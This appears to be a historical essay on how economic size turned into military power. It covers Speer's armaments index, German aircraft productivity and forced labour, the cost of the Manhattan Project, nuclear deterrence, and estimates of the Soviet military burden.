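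The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945, reprinted 1987) began work in November 1944 to find out what Allied bombing had achieved. It had posts for 1,150 people, some of whom followed close behind the front to save German records. Its staff also interviewed Speer and most of the other surviving leaders, but could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. Its directors included Theodore Wright, who had proposed the learning curve, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who oversaw the division that wrote its main economic report, *The effects of strategic bombing on the German war economy* (1945).

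In 1935 and 1938 the German Statistical Office counted machine tools, the power-driven machines that cut and shape metal. It distinguished 174 types in 27 branches of metalworking and recorded their age and size. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) matched these censuses with surveys that the magazine *American Machinist* made every five years. For the war years they relied on German sales data and on Wagenführ.

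The most detailed records are the annual audits of aircraft firms by the Deutsche Revisions- und Treuhand, a state-owned auditing company. They cover sales, prices, costs and the workforce, and sometimes list every machine a firm bought that year. *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) uses the audits of six firms and the company files of a seventh, Henschel. The seven firms made up about half of the German aircraft industry.

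### Why the armaments index misleads

The output index was 103 in January 1942, 97 in February, 129 in March and 322 in July 1944. Output therefore rose by 222 per cent from the January and February average, but by 150 per cent from March. Speer cannot have done much to cause the March jump, because he had been in office for only a few weeks and even a simple fighter took six months to make, from raw material to finished aircraft.

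Budraß and colleagues say that Speer's officials deliberately chose two months of low output as the base. The choice was less blatant than this suggests, because output in those months was close to the 1941 average of 98, but 1941 was itself a poor year. Weapons output, which excludes tanks and aircraft, fell from 126 in July 1941 to 83 in December. Ammunition output rose from 178 in July 1940 to about 320 in July 1944, an increase of roughly 80 per cent in four years. That comparison understates the growth, because July 1940 was an unusually good month.

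Suppose a country's factories make 120 guns a month in the first year of a war, 80 a month during a bad winter the next year, and 240 a month two years after that. An index of monthly output then reaches 300 if the winter is set at 100, but only 200 if the first year is. If 30 of the 240 guns came from factories in occupied countries and 20 were repaired guns, the country's own factories made 190 new guns a month, 58 per cent more than in the first year.

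Speer's index also had both of these other faults. It included weapons from the occupied countries, and in occupied Poland arms output for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. The aircraft firm Arado received components and complete aircraft from Denmark and France. The index also counted older equipment returned from repair, which took much less work than building it new. Budraß and colleagues do not estimate how much either fault added to the total.

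The figures for productivity are even less reliable. Wagenführ estimated that output tripled between the beginning of 1942 and the summer of 1944 while the number of arms workers in Germany rose by 30 per cent, so output per worker more than doubled. But his output figures included weapons made abroad, while his count of workers left out the people who made them. He admitted that this might overstate the growth in productivity.

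### Did Germany hold back on purpose?

The historian Alan Milward argued in the 1960s that Germany had deliberately limited its mobilisation before 1942. On this view, Hitler planned a series of short campaigns that each needed few weapons, and turned to full mobilisation only after the defeat at Moscow in December 1941. Milward's explanation for the rapid rise in output that followed was that so much capacity was still in civilian use.

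The Strategic Bombing Survey had reached a similar conclusion in 1945. It found that much of German industry worked a single shift, that fewer women joined the industrial workforce than in the First World War, and that civilian consumption was high in the early war years. It also reported that by September 1941 Hitler was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. Weapons output fell that autumn, which is consistent with such an order.

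From the late 1930s to 1940, the aircraft firms' plant and equipment grew by an average of 18 per cent a year and their manual workforce by 24 per cent, which does not suggest that they were preparing for a short war. After 1941, growth slowed to about 8 and 10 per cent a year. To measure plant, Budraß and colleagues had to correct the firms' balance sheets, because tax rules let firms write off new machines much faster than they wore out, and leased factories did not appear at all. They added back the special write-offs, applied normal depreciation, and included leased plants where they had figures.

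Their evidence also gives a different reason for the single shifts. The firms had enough machines for a second shift but could not find the workers, because the armed forces had drafted 7.4 million men by 1941. So the firms made their existing workers work longer hours. At Junkers, the largest of the firms, the average week rose from 53 hours in 1938–39 to 58 in 1940–41.

The Survey's account of women is better supported. Women fell from 20 per cent of Arado's manual workers in 1939 to 15 per cent in 1941, and at one Arado plant 74 per cent of the women left in 1940 alone. The audits give no reason, but the government paid a soldier's wife up to 85 per cent of her husband's former wage, which gave many women less reason to work in a factory. The government could have paid less if it had been determined to mobilise everyone.

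According to Harrison's figures, Germany was already putting about as large a share of its income into the war in 1940 and 1941 as Britain was. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Germany deliberately kept its war effort small. Tooze also denies that the short-war plan existed. He attributes the victory over France to two improvisations, the pact with Stalin and a risky late change to the plan of attack. Milward seems right that German leaders expected a quick victory in 1941 and cut some production because of it, but the economy was already heavily mobilised.

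### Did Speer make the factories efficient?

Richard Overy accepts that Germany was trying hard before 1942 but argues that it wasted much of the effort. Besides the frequent design changes, he blames the large number of weapon types and the cost-plus contracts that were common until 1942. Speer reduced the number of types, limited design changes, and cut work such as polishing that didn't improve a weapon's performance. He also made firms share their methods through committees. In May 1942 the government ordered a general switch to fixed prices.

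The aircraft industry had already made several of these changes, including the switch to fixed prices in 1937. In 1938 Hermann Göring, who headed the air ministry, ordered several firms to concentrate on one twin-engined bomber, the Junkers 88. Junkers made every major component, while the others made some of the parts and assembled aircraft. Junkers also showed the other firms its methods, and Speer may have modelled his committees on this arrangement. The air ministry controlled aircraft production until March 1944, so Speer influenced it only indirectly for his first two years.

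The labour needed to build a Ju 88 fell sharply before Speer arrived. Three of the firms averaged 100,000 hours per aircraft in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. The average rose temporarily in the spring of 1940, when two inexperienced firms joined Junkers in building it, and again a year later, when all three changed to a new version. By September 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000 hours per aircraft.

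Budraß and colleagues also calculated value added per manual worker, which is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and parts it bought, divided by its number of manual workers. The table gives the average annual growth in this measure for the firms in their sample.

| 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

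*Growth in value added per manual worker, from Budraß and colleagues.*

These rates imply a rise of 59 per cent over the four years before Speer and 7 per cent over his first two. The second figure is probably too low. Labour per Ju 88 more than halved over roughly the same period, but the air ministry kept lowering the price it paid, so each bomber added less to the firms' recorded output. The paper acknowledges this problem and adds that longer working hours partly offset it. Even so, hours per bomber fell more slowly than before 1942, as one would expect from firms further along the learning curve.

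The workers cannot have done most of the learning, because they did not stay long enough. In every year from 1939 to 1942, people hired that year made up about 40 per cent of the Junkers workforce. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers learned how to organise the work. The Junkers auditor credited the savings of 1941–42 mainly to better methods and assembly lines. At Siebel, a smaller firm, assembly lines also cut the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one Ju 88 from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943.

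This looks a lot like the rationalisation that Overy describes, and some of it took place while Speer was minister. The audits therefore do not show that rationalisation was unimportant, though they are much better evidence that Speer did not start it.

He did not end the waste either. The Heinkel works at Oranienburg, near Berlin, had one of the most productive workforces in the sample in 1940. The air ministry then moved it from building one bomber to making wings for the Ju 88, to another bomber in 1942, and to a fighter about two years later. Output per worker fell as the plant replaced machines and retrained people. In mid-1943 the ministry told Henschel to prepare for a new heavy fighter, then withdrew the order when the plant was almost ready. The ministry sent the firm back to the Ju 88 and cancelled that aircraft in 1944.

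### How far do the aircraft results extend?

Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German arms output, and the seven firms made up about half of the aircraft industry, so the audits cover perhaps a fifth of the total. They are also least useful for studying army weapons, the area where Speer had the most power. Budraß and colleagues had expected aircraft to be typical of arms production but came to doubt it, and said they would have to study other industries before generalising.

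Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, reached the same conclusion about aircraft but gave outsourcing more of the credit. In an example from the earlier paper, the Leipzig firm ATG stopped making tail units and engine mountings in 1943, passed the work to outside companies, and improved its productivity sharply.

Scherner and Streb, who co-wrote the earlier paper, extended its argument to the whole arms industry in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (2016). They revised the series for output and productivity and found no break in 1942. Instead, 1941 stood out because both fell in Germany that year. They suggest that firms lost time moving work to subcontractors and installing new machines. If so, some of the growth in Speer's first year was a recovery from this slump and drew on investments firms had already made.

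Tanks fit this view least well. By July 1944 the index was 589 for tanks and 367 for aircraft. Speer controlled tank production directly and probably did increase it, though partly by giving tank makers steel that other industries then could not use. In the chapter *Disintegration* of *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze (2006) quotes an admission in a ministry diary that the tank programme had survived the bombing of 1943 with the help of extra steel from "secret sources".

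Tooze thinks Germany, like Britain, produced about as many weapons as one would expect from its prewar industry. Speer's claims of a miracle were politically useful because they suggested that better organisation could still win the war. In June 1944, with the Allies in Normandy and the eastern front collapsing, Speer was giving slide shows of the rising index.

On present evidence, continuous growth best explains aircraft production and probably arms production as a whole. It is also consistent with parts of the other two explanations, since Hitler did cut orders in 1941 and the assembly lines did save labour.

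### German and American metalworking

Ristuccia and Tooze compared the German and American metalworking industries over a longer period, beginning with their peak before the Depression.

| 1944 (1929 = 100) | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 325 | 382 |
| Employment | 222 | 233 |
| Output per worker | 147 | 164 |

*Indices from Ristuccia and Tooze. Each country's own 1929 level is 100.*

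The two industries grew at similar rates, but an American metalworker produced at least twice as much as a German one both at the start and in 1944. Most of the German growth in output per worker came during the war, since the figure was only 97 in 1939 and rose by about half over the next five years. Wagenführ's figures for arms production imply more than twice that increase in half the time.

Historians have often attributed the American lead to the use of special-purpose machines, while German craftsmen used general-purpose lathes. The Bombing Survey found that Germany had more machine tools per worker than the United States by the end of the war, which it attributed to German firms hoarding old-fashioned tools as protection against inflation.

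The censuses do not support this. In 1938 a third of German machine tools were less than eight years old, while at the end of 1939 only 29 per cent of American ones were less than ten years old. German firms had also bought many of the grinding machines and automatic lathes that American car makers used. By January 1945 Germany had 1.57 million machine tools and the United States 1.52 million, so German industry had 47 per cent more machine tools per worker. The old account is still partly true, because Germany had almost three times as many ordinary engine lathes per worker as the United States, but less than a third as many of the expensive automatic lathes that worked on several pieces at once.

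Ristuccia and Tooze estimate how much of the growth in output came from extra machines and workers, giving machines a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7. Between 1929 and 1944, the number of German machines rose by 125 per cent and employment by 122 per cent, which accounts for 0.3 × 125 + 0.7 × 122 = 123 percentage points of growth. Output rose by 225 per cent, which leaves 102 points for better use of both. American industry added only 36 per cent more machines and 133 per cent more workers, but its output rose by 282 per cent, so the same calculation leaves 178 points for better use.

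Adding percentages works well only for small changes. Multiplying the growth in machines and labour instead, with the same weights, gives an efficiency gain of about 46 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in the United States. Both gains are smaller than originally estimated, but the American gain is still larger.

Germany therefore kept pace with the growth of American output per worker only by investing far more. Ristuccia and Tooze point out that instead of each machine tool, Germany could have had another artillery piece, or a tractor that would have freed farm workers for the army. They also think the German figures understate what managers got out of their workers, many of whom were half-starved prisoners.

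### Forced labour

As the army drafted German men, the arms plants replaced them with foreigners, most of whom were forced to work there. By September 1943 foreign civilians made up more than a third of the workforce at Junkers. Prisoners of war and concentration camp prisoners made up about 2 per cent there, but a far larger share at Heinkel's Oranienburg works.

| Heinkel-Oranienburg | Germans | Concentration camp prisoners | All manual workers |
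|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 7,073 | 0 | 9,347 |
| September 1942 | 5,773 | 1,144 | 10,456 |
| March 1943 | 4,410 | 4,107 | 11,799 |
| March 1944 | 3,656 | 6,240 | 11,706 |

*Numbers from the audits in Budraß and colleagues. The remaining workers were foreign civilians and prisoners of war.*

Heinkel had first wanted the prisoners for a second shift, but within two years they made up more than half of its workforce. The firm even asked them for ideas to improve production. An air ministry document put the output of Russian women and skilled Czechs at 90 to 100 per cent of that of Germans, and of Russian workers in general at 60 to 80 per cent. These are Nazi estimates of people working under threat, but they show that officials did not believe their own propaganda about inferior workers.

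In March 1944 the aircraft industry was using 36,000 concentration camp prisoners, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, hoped to raise the number to 90,000. The Messerschmitt fighter works at Regensburg took parts from the camps at Flossenbürg and Mauthausen, and by that summer the SS supplied an estimated 35 per cent of the output credited to the works. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg and its satellite camps, and many thousands more at Mauthausen. Erhard Milch, who ran air force production, said he would have any prisoner of war who refused to work "hanged, right in his own factory".

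Until 1944 the Nazis kept Jewish prisoners out of arms plants. That spring, after Germany occupied Hungary, the SS began deporting 12,000 to 14,000 Hungarian Jews a day. It selected some at Auschwitz for work and murdered most of the others. On 26 May, at a meeting that Speer attended, aircraft officials complained that the first trains had brought only children, women and old men. Tooze reports that of about 509,000 Jews deported from Hungary, more than 120,000 survived the war as forced labourers.

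Tooze estimates that 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, many of them Soviet soldiers, died from the conditions in which Germany held them. Gordon notes that they could have eased the labour shortage. Germany starved millions of them even as it searched for workers throughout the war. The regime's racial aims explain this better than any economic calculation does.

### What did bombing do to output in 1943 and 1944?

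The British air force flew at night because it had lost too many aircraft by day, and it bombed cities because it could not reliably find factories in the dark. The Americans attacked particular plants in daylight, but only about a fifth of their bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The Bombing Survey estimated that the air war killed 300,000 German civilians and left 7.5 million people homeless.

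The Survey concluded that the city raids had no substantial effect on German arms output before the autumn of 1944. In the ten cities it studied, production usually recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the outskirts, where fewer bombs fell, and firms had enough spare machines to replace the ones they lost.

But output did stop growing. The armaments index rose from 97 in February 1942 to about 232 in May 1943, or roughly 6 per cent a month. In February 1944 it was still 231. If the index had kept growing at even half the earlier rate, it would have been about 30 per cent higher by then. Shortages of labour and steel would probably have slowed growth anyway, so bombing cannot account for all of the difference. The effect of bombing on aircraft output is easier to see. The Allies made aircraft factories their first priority in June 1943, and aircraft output fell by a fifth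 between October and December.

In late February 1944 American bombers attacked all the major aircraft factories on six consecutive days. The air ministry then agreed to share control with Speer's ministry in a joint Fighter Staff. Monthly production rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September, including almost 2,900 fighters. By weight, output doubled between February and July. The whole armaments index rose by about 40 per cent in those five months, and aircraft accounted for two thirds of the increase. Tooze argues that Speer owes much of his reputation to this late surge, because in his first two years the index had grown by only about 130 per cent.

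The Fighter Staff imposed a 72-hour week and had priority for materials, food and transport. Speer told journalists in June that it had also taken over capacity from the tank industry. But since an aircraft took at least six months to make, much of the increase up to July came from decisions that the air ministry had made in 1943. The ministry had obtained 560,000 extra workers that year and expanded engine production. In the autumn it had also proposed a very similar fighter programme, which Speer's deputy, Karl Otto Saur, had called impossible. These points come from a report by the air ministry, which had an interest in sharing the credit, but the timing supports its account.

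The new fighters did little to protect Germany. The air force lost more than half of its fighters in March 1944, about half in May and again about half in June. From January to May, the Allies killed or disabled as many German fighter pilots as the air force had at the start of the year.

From the autumn of 1944 the bombing was far heavier, and much of it hit railways as well as cities. The Survey found that it knocked out the steel industry and badly damaged the electricity supply. The armaments index fell from 322 in July to 263 in December and 227 in January 1945. By then Germany was also losing territory and raw materials on every side, and the Survey did not estimate how much of the collapse the city raids caused.

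## Why did armed strength diverge from economic size after 1945?

By 1987 Japan had a larger economy than the Soviet Union, according to *Wealth and Power*, a chapter from a 2001 book by the political scientist John Mearsheimer. Yet Japan had no nuclear weapons and only about 250,000 people in uniform, while the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads and about five million people in uniform. The United States also had weak forces for the size of its economy in 1939, but it mobilised and closed the gap within a few years. Japan never tried to do the same, and the Soviet Union maintained forces for four decades that rivalled those of the much richer United States.

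### The atomic bomb as an industrial product

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 per cent of this went on the plants needed to make enough uranium-235 and plutonium, the two materials that could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

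| Site | Purpose | Cost, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium, by gas diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium, by magnets | 478 | 25% |
| Hanford | Plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos | Design and assembly | 74 | 4% |
| Everything else | | 436 | 23% |

*Costs from Wellerstein, at the prices of the time.*

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and almost all the rest is a slightly heavier form with the same chemistry. The K-25 plant in Tennessee, an enormous building full of pumps, forced a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly faster. Each pass could raise the ratio of light to heavy uranium by at most 0.43 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent uranium-235, a typical figure for weapons, means raising that ratio about 1,240-fold, which would take at least about 1,660 passes (1.0043¹⁶⁶⁰ ≈ 1,240).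 Real barriers worked less well, and in 1945 K-25 sent partly enriched uranium to the Y-12 plant for further enrichment.

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after serious work began. Many more people passed through it, because the construction crews at Hanford lost an average of a fifth of their workers every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project in all. The figure is rough because he assumed a single, constant replacement rate for the whole project, and it counts twice anyone who left and came back.

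The atomic bomb accounted for less than 1 per cent of the United States' spending on the war. In 1996 prices, the government spent $20 billion on the bomb up to August 1945 and $64 billion on tanks, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The government could therefore afford to try several methods at once without knowing which would work, and it built heavy-water plants in case the Hanford reactor design failed. Wellerstein argues that German physicists were not far behind in theory, but that Germany never turned the theory into an industrial programme.

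Only a rich country could build the first atomic bomb, but poorer countries later built their own. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, only four years after a ruinous war. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, a share of the population similar to that of the American project. Soviet scientists had help from spies, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. China was poor when it tested a bomb in 1964, as was North Korea in 2006.

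### How can a small arsenal deter a large economy?

More factories help a country win a war of attrition, but nuclear weapons let the weaker side threaten the stronger side's cities at the start of a war, before those factories make a difference. The weaker state needs only enough warheads left after a surprise attack to do damage that outweighs what the attacker could hope to gain, even if it can't win the war or match its opponent's arsenal. French strategists used this argument in the 1960s to justify a small nuclear force against a much larger Soviet one.

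Suppose a small state has 100 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. It fires the remaining ten, and the attacker's defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the attacker faces an 89 per cent chance of losing at least one city. To bring that down to 10 per cent, its defences would have to stop each warhead with a probability of about 99 per cent. (The calculation assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently.)

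A richer attacker has an advantage only if it can buy better ways to find or stop the defender's nuclear warheads. Britain and France make their warheads hard to find by always keeping at least one missile submarine at sea. The discussion of AI-run factories covers whether AI could overcome such measures.

Nuclear deterrence costs more than the warheads alone. Wellerstein points out that most American nuclear spending in the Cold War went on bombers, missiles and submarines to deliver the weapons. President Eisenhower's government still thought a nuclear strategy was cheaper than matching the Soviet army, and it relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s partly to hold down the defence budget.

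A nuclear threat is believable only when a country's survival is at stake. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although many people believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both attacks targeted outlying or occupied territory, where nuclear retaliation would have been grossly disproportionate. Mearsheimer argues that armies remain the core of military power even in a nuclear world, because only they can conquer territory. Nuclear weapons did not make armies redundant, but no state has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed one, and wars of conquest were the kind in which a larger economy had counted most. Deterrence is the most likely reason that no state has tried, although there have been few nuclear powers and some of them had no enemy that wanted to conquer them.

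### How did the Soviet Union match American forces?

The CIA estimated that the Soviet forces of 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, when the United States was spending $204 billion. It also estimated that military spending took about 14 per cent of gross national product (a measure similar to GDP) in the Soviet Union and 7 per cent in the United States. These figures imply that the Soviet economy was a little under three fifths the size of the American one. In terms of M = Y × s × e, the Soviet Union made up for a smaller economy (Y) by spending twice the share of it (s) on its military.

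Comparing Soviet and American forces at American prices makes the Soviet forces look larger because it values their soldiers at American pay. In a hypothetical example, the Soviet side has 400 soldiers and 80 tanks, and the American side has 200 soldiers and 100 tanks. A tank costs 20 in both countries, but a soldier costs 1 in the Soviet Union and 5 in the United States, where soldiers are volunteers on decent wages. At American prices, the Soviet force costs 3,600 and the American force 3,000. At Soviet prices, the Soviet force costs 2,000 and the American force 2,200.

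| | Soviet force | American force | Soviet ÷ American |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Soviet prices | 2,000 | 2,200 | 0.91 |
| At American prices | 3,600 | 3,000 | 1.20 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each look stronger when their militaries are valued at the other's prices, because each uses more of whatever is cheap at home. The choice of prices also affects estimates of the share of GNP spent on defence. CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* put the Soviet share at about 8 per cent in roubles and 11 per cent in dollars.

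The Soviet government could take such a large share because it set spending on weapons and investment first, and households got what was left. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) explains that this worked mainly through the budget. Production plans fixed how much steel, fuel and machinery the country would make, but not who would get them. When the armed forces received more roubles, they could claim more of these goods, and civilian consumption fell. Conscripts were cheap because they faced punishment if they left, whereas factories had to pay workers enough to keep them.

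The Soviet Union was also large and good at making weapons. Harrison's *Providing for Defense* describes it as a fairly poor country with far more military power than others at its level of development. But it had less help from its allies than the United States did. Mearsheimer points out that the Americans could spend a smaller share of their output on defense partly because West Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Italy were on their side, while the Soviet allies were poor. Even when the Soviet Union matched American forces, it still faced the rest of a rich alliance.

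### How heavy was the Soviet military burden?

Estimates of Soviet military spending in 1980 range from under 3 per cent of GNP to more than 17 per cent. They include figures from William Lee, a former CIA employee who became a critic of the agency; Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar; and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
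|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, on the basis disclosed in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

*Estimates collected by Harrison.*

The lowest figure for Soviet military spending, the government's own, was deliberately false. From the 1960s or earlier, officials moved the cost of weapons and military research into civilian parts of the budget so that the government could claim restraint in arms control talks. The published figure covered little more than running costs.

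Western analysts had to work around this. The CIA used intelligence to count tanks, missiles and soldiers, then multiplied each count by an estimated price. Lee took the output of the machinery industry, subtracted the civilian machines he could account for, and assumed the rest was weapons. This subtraction magnifies errors. If machinery output is 100 and civilian use is 80, a 5 per cent error in the civilian figure changes the weapons estimate by a fifth. The CIA's method had problems too. A leaked total for 1970 was more than double the CIA's estimate. The agency then raised its estimate, but insisted that it would have done so anyway.

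People involved in the dispute over Soviet military spending had reasons to prefer particular estimates. Lee thought that the CIA was helping a Soviet deception. According to the 1988 news story *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, scholars writing for SIPRI put the Soviet military burden at 10 to 15 per cent and said that high CIA estimates had helped President Reagan win approval for his own arms build-up.

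In May 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a new figure for that year's military spending: 77.3 billion roubles, or 8.4 per cent of GDP. The Hoover Institution describes how officials had prepared it. In 1987 one of them proposed constructing a figure that would include the spending already published and show a burden no lighter than those of the main capitalist countries. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure because he thought the true figure was too small for anyone to believe.

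The 1989 figure of 8 per cent of GNP was low partly because arms factories sold to the military at subsidised prices. Harrison, using Steinberg's data, shows that the ministry paid 34.2 billion roubles for weapons in 1988, while subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers came to another 44.7 billion. Each rouble the ministry spent on weapons therefore bought what would otherwise have cost 2.3. Adding those subsidies to the 1989 budget raises it to about 122 billion roubles, or 13 per cent of GNP. Steinberg's upper limit for total defence spending that year, including hidden costs, was 133 billion, close to 15 per cent. Most of the gap between 8 and 15 per cent therefore comes from pricing the same weapons differently.

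Some estimates were higher still. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for stronger defence, arrived at 23 to 25 per cent in 1989 by including pensions, more research and parts of the space programme. Harrison also examined a document that appears to be a secret Soviet report from 1981 and implies a burden of more than a fifth of GNP. But many of its entries are suspiciously exact percentages, unlike those in a real budget. Maintenance, for instance, is exactly 40 per cent of the five-year total. Nobody knows where the document had been before a British economist received a photocopy in the post. Harrison rated the evidence for its authenticity at 21 points out of 40, little better than even.

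The most believable range for the Soviet military burden is 13–17 per cent, because several different methods lead to it. It is less clear whether the burden rose over time. The CIA said in the early 1980s that it had been roughly constant since 1965, but a joint CIA and DIA report later said that it had risen from 12–14 per cent in the early 1970s to 15–17 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, 1986). Even at the lower end, the Soviet Union's peacetime burden was close to Britain's in 1939.

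### Did the burden cause the Soviet decline?

Heavy military spending certainly made the Soviet people poorer. It is harder to show that it slowed the economy's growth or caused the Soviet collapse, though many people believe that the arms race bankrupted the country.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and spends 10 on the military, 25 on investment and 65 on consumption. If military spending rises to 15 and consumption falls to 60, people are permanently about 8 per cent worse off, but the economy can keep growing as before because investment has not changed. If the extra 5 comes out of investment instead, growth slows for some years while the stock of machines and buildings adjusts to a smaller size. In standard economic theory, growth then returns to its old rate, but output stays lower than it would have been.

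The Soviet economy may not have adjusted so easily. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. It attributes the slowdown mainly to the government adding machines faster than workers, so that each new machine added less to output than the one before. Such an economy has to invest a rising share of its output to keep growing, which makes a fixed military burden harder to bear each year. The paper also found some evidence that military spending contributed modestly to the decline.

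Another version of the argument depends on the arms race. If the American economy grew faster, the United States could raise its military spending without strain, while the Soviet Union would need to spend a rising share of output to keep up and would eventually have to cut investment, consumption or defence. Harrison objects that Gorbachev chose to cut defence and the economy began to collapse in 1990 anyway. But former Soviet officials whom Harrison cites put the peak of military spending in 1988–89, so the cuts had barely begun by then and had little time to help.

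A better objection is that the burden had been heavy for decades without causing a crisis. When Soviet officials argued in 1987 over whether to disclose the military budget, they did not describe it as unbearable. Akhromeev even wanted to let people believe it was larger than it was, to excuse low living standards. He may have been wrong about the cost, since subsidies and conscription hid so much of it, but these officials were the people who would have had to raise the alarm.

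None of these tests measures how much talent the arms industry took. The military had first claim on the best engineers and electronics, but a share of GNP counts them at their official prices. Even with this priority, the military was falling behind. In 1984 the government dismissed Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeev's predecessor, after he said publicly that Soviet industry was losing ground to American industry and that Soviet weapons would soon be inferior. The military burden probably made the Soviet economy's problems worse, but countries with similar economic systems and much lighter burdens, such as Hungary and Romania, also stagnated in the 1980s.

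### Why did West Germany and Japan hold back?

The victors disarmed Germany and Japan in 1945. Japan's 1947 constitution, drafted under the American occupation, renounces war and bars the country from maintaining armed forces. Japanese governments later interpreted this to allow forces for self-defence. West Germany had no army until 1955, when it joined NATO, the American-led alliance. In return for permission to rearm, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Both countries later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from having nuclear weapons.

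Mearsheimer says that the United States did not allow either country to build the forces of a great power. This is largely true of nuclear weapons, but the American government often wanted more conventional forces than its allies would provide. In 1953 American negotiators asked Japan for more than 300,000 ground troops, and the Japanese offered 180,000. Shigeru Yoshida, the prime minister, preferred to spend on reconstruction and leave defence to the Americans, and he faced strong opposition to rearmament at home. In 1960 huge protests against a revised security treaty with the United States helped bring down one of his successors. From 1976 Japan's formal policy was to keep military spending within 1 per cent of GNP. At that rate, a country with an economy as large as the Soviet Union's would spend about a fifteenth as much on its forces as the Soviet Union did.

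West Germany was much less restrained. It introduced conscription in 1956 and by the 1980s supplied the largest West European army on NATO's central front.

| | 1963 | 1990 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, share of GDP | about 5% | 2.5–3% | 1.3–1.5% |
| People in the armed forces | about 400,000 | just under 500,000 | about 184,000 |

*Rounded figures, for West Germany in 1963 and 1990 (before unification) and united Germany in 2021. Definitions of military spending vary slightly.*

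Between 1963 and 1990 the share of output that West Germany spent on defence fell by almost half, but its forces grew. Output more than doubled in those years, so a smaller share could pay for a larger army. After 1990 the forces shrank. West Germany had had more than 4,000 tanks, and by 2021 united Germany had about 300. The treaty that settled the terms of unification limited the armed forces to 370,000 people, about twice as many as Germany had in 2021, so the limit cannot explain why they became so small. Germany no longer had an enemy on its border, unification was expensive, and governments could save money on defence without losing votes. In 2014 Germany joined the other NATO members in aiming to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence within a decade, but in 2021 it was still well short.

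Low military spending was probably not the main reason these countries grew rich. West Germany spent about 5 per cent of GDP on defence during some of its fastest growth. Harrison's survey of earlier research also found no consistent link across countries between military spending and long-run growth in peacetime.

### The power to tax and the reasons to arm

In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria argued that a rich nation can have a weak state. He thought a country's role abroad depends on how much of the nation's wealth its government can extract and how freely its leaders can use it. His main example is the United States after the Civil War. It was becoming one of the richest countries in the world, but the federal government had few officials and little revenue, and Congress blocked many of the president's plans. In 1870, for example, the Senate rejected a treaty to annex what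 is now the Dominican Republic. Zakaria found that the United States passed up most of its chances to expand before about 1890 and took most of those that came later, when the presidency and the federal bureaucracy had grown stronger.

Mearsheimer gives three reasons why wealth and military power diverge. States devote different shares of their wealth to the military (s), turn that wealth into weapons with different efficiency (e), and buy different kinds of forces. His main example of efficiency is Soviet and German arms production in the Second World War. The kind of force matters because a strong navy, for instance, cannot occupy an enemy's country.

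The two authors differ most over what determines the share of its wealth a state spends on defence. Mearsheimer argues that a state often spends little because larger forces would gain it nothing. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain had close to 70 per cent of the industrial strength of the European great powers, measured by iron, steel and energy use, yet it spent a smaller share of its wealth on defence than any of its rivals. A large British army would have struggled to invade the continent across the Channel, and Britain did not need one to defend itself. He gives a similar explanation for the small American army of the late nineteenth century. The United States could dominate its neighbours cheaply, and the European powers were an ocean away.

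In that American case, Mearsheimer better explains the size of the army, though not necessarily the missed chances to expand. The Union had about a million men under arms in the spring of 1865 and disbanded nearly all of them within a few years. Having just raised an army that large, the government could have kept more of it if it had faced a serious threat.

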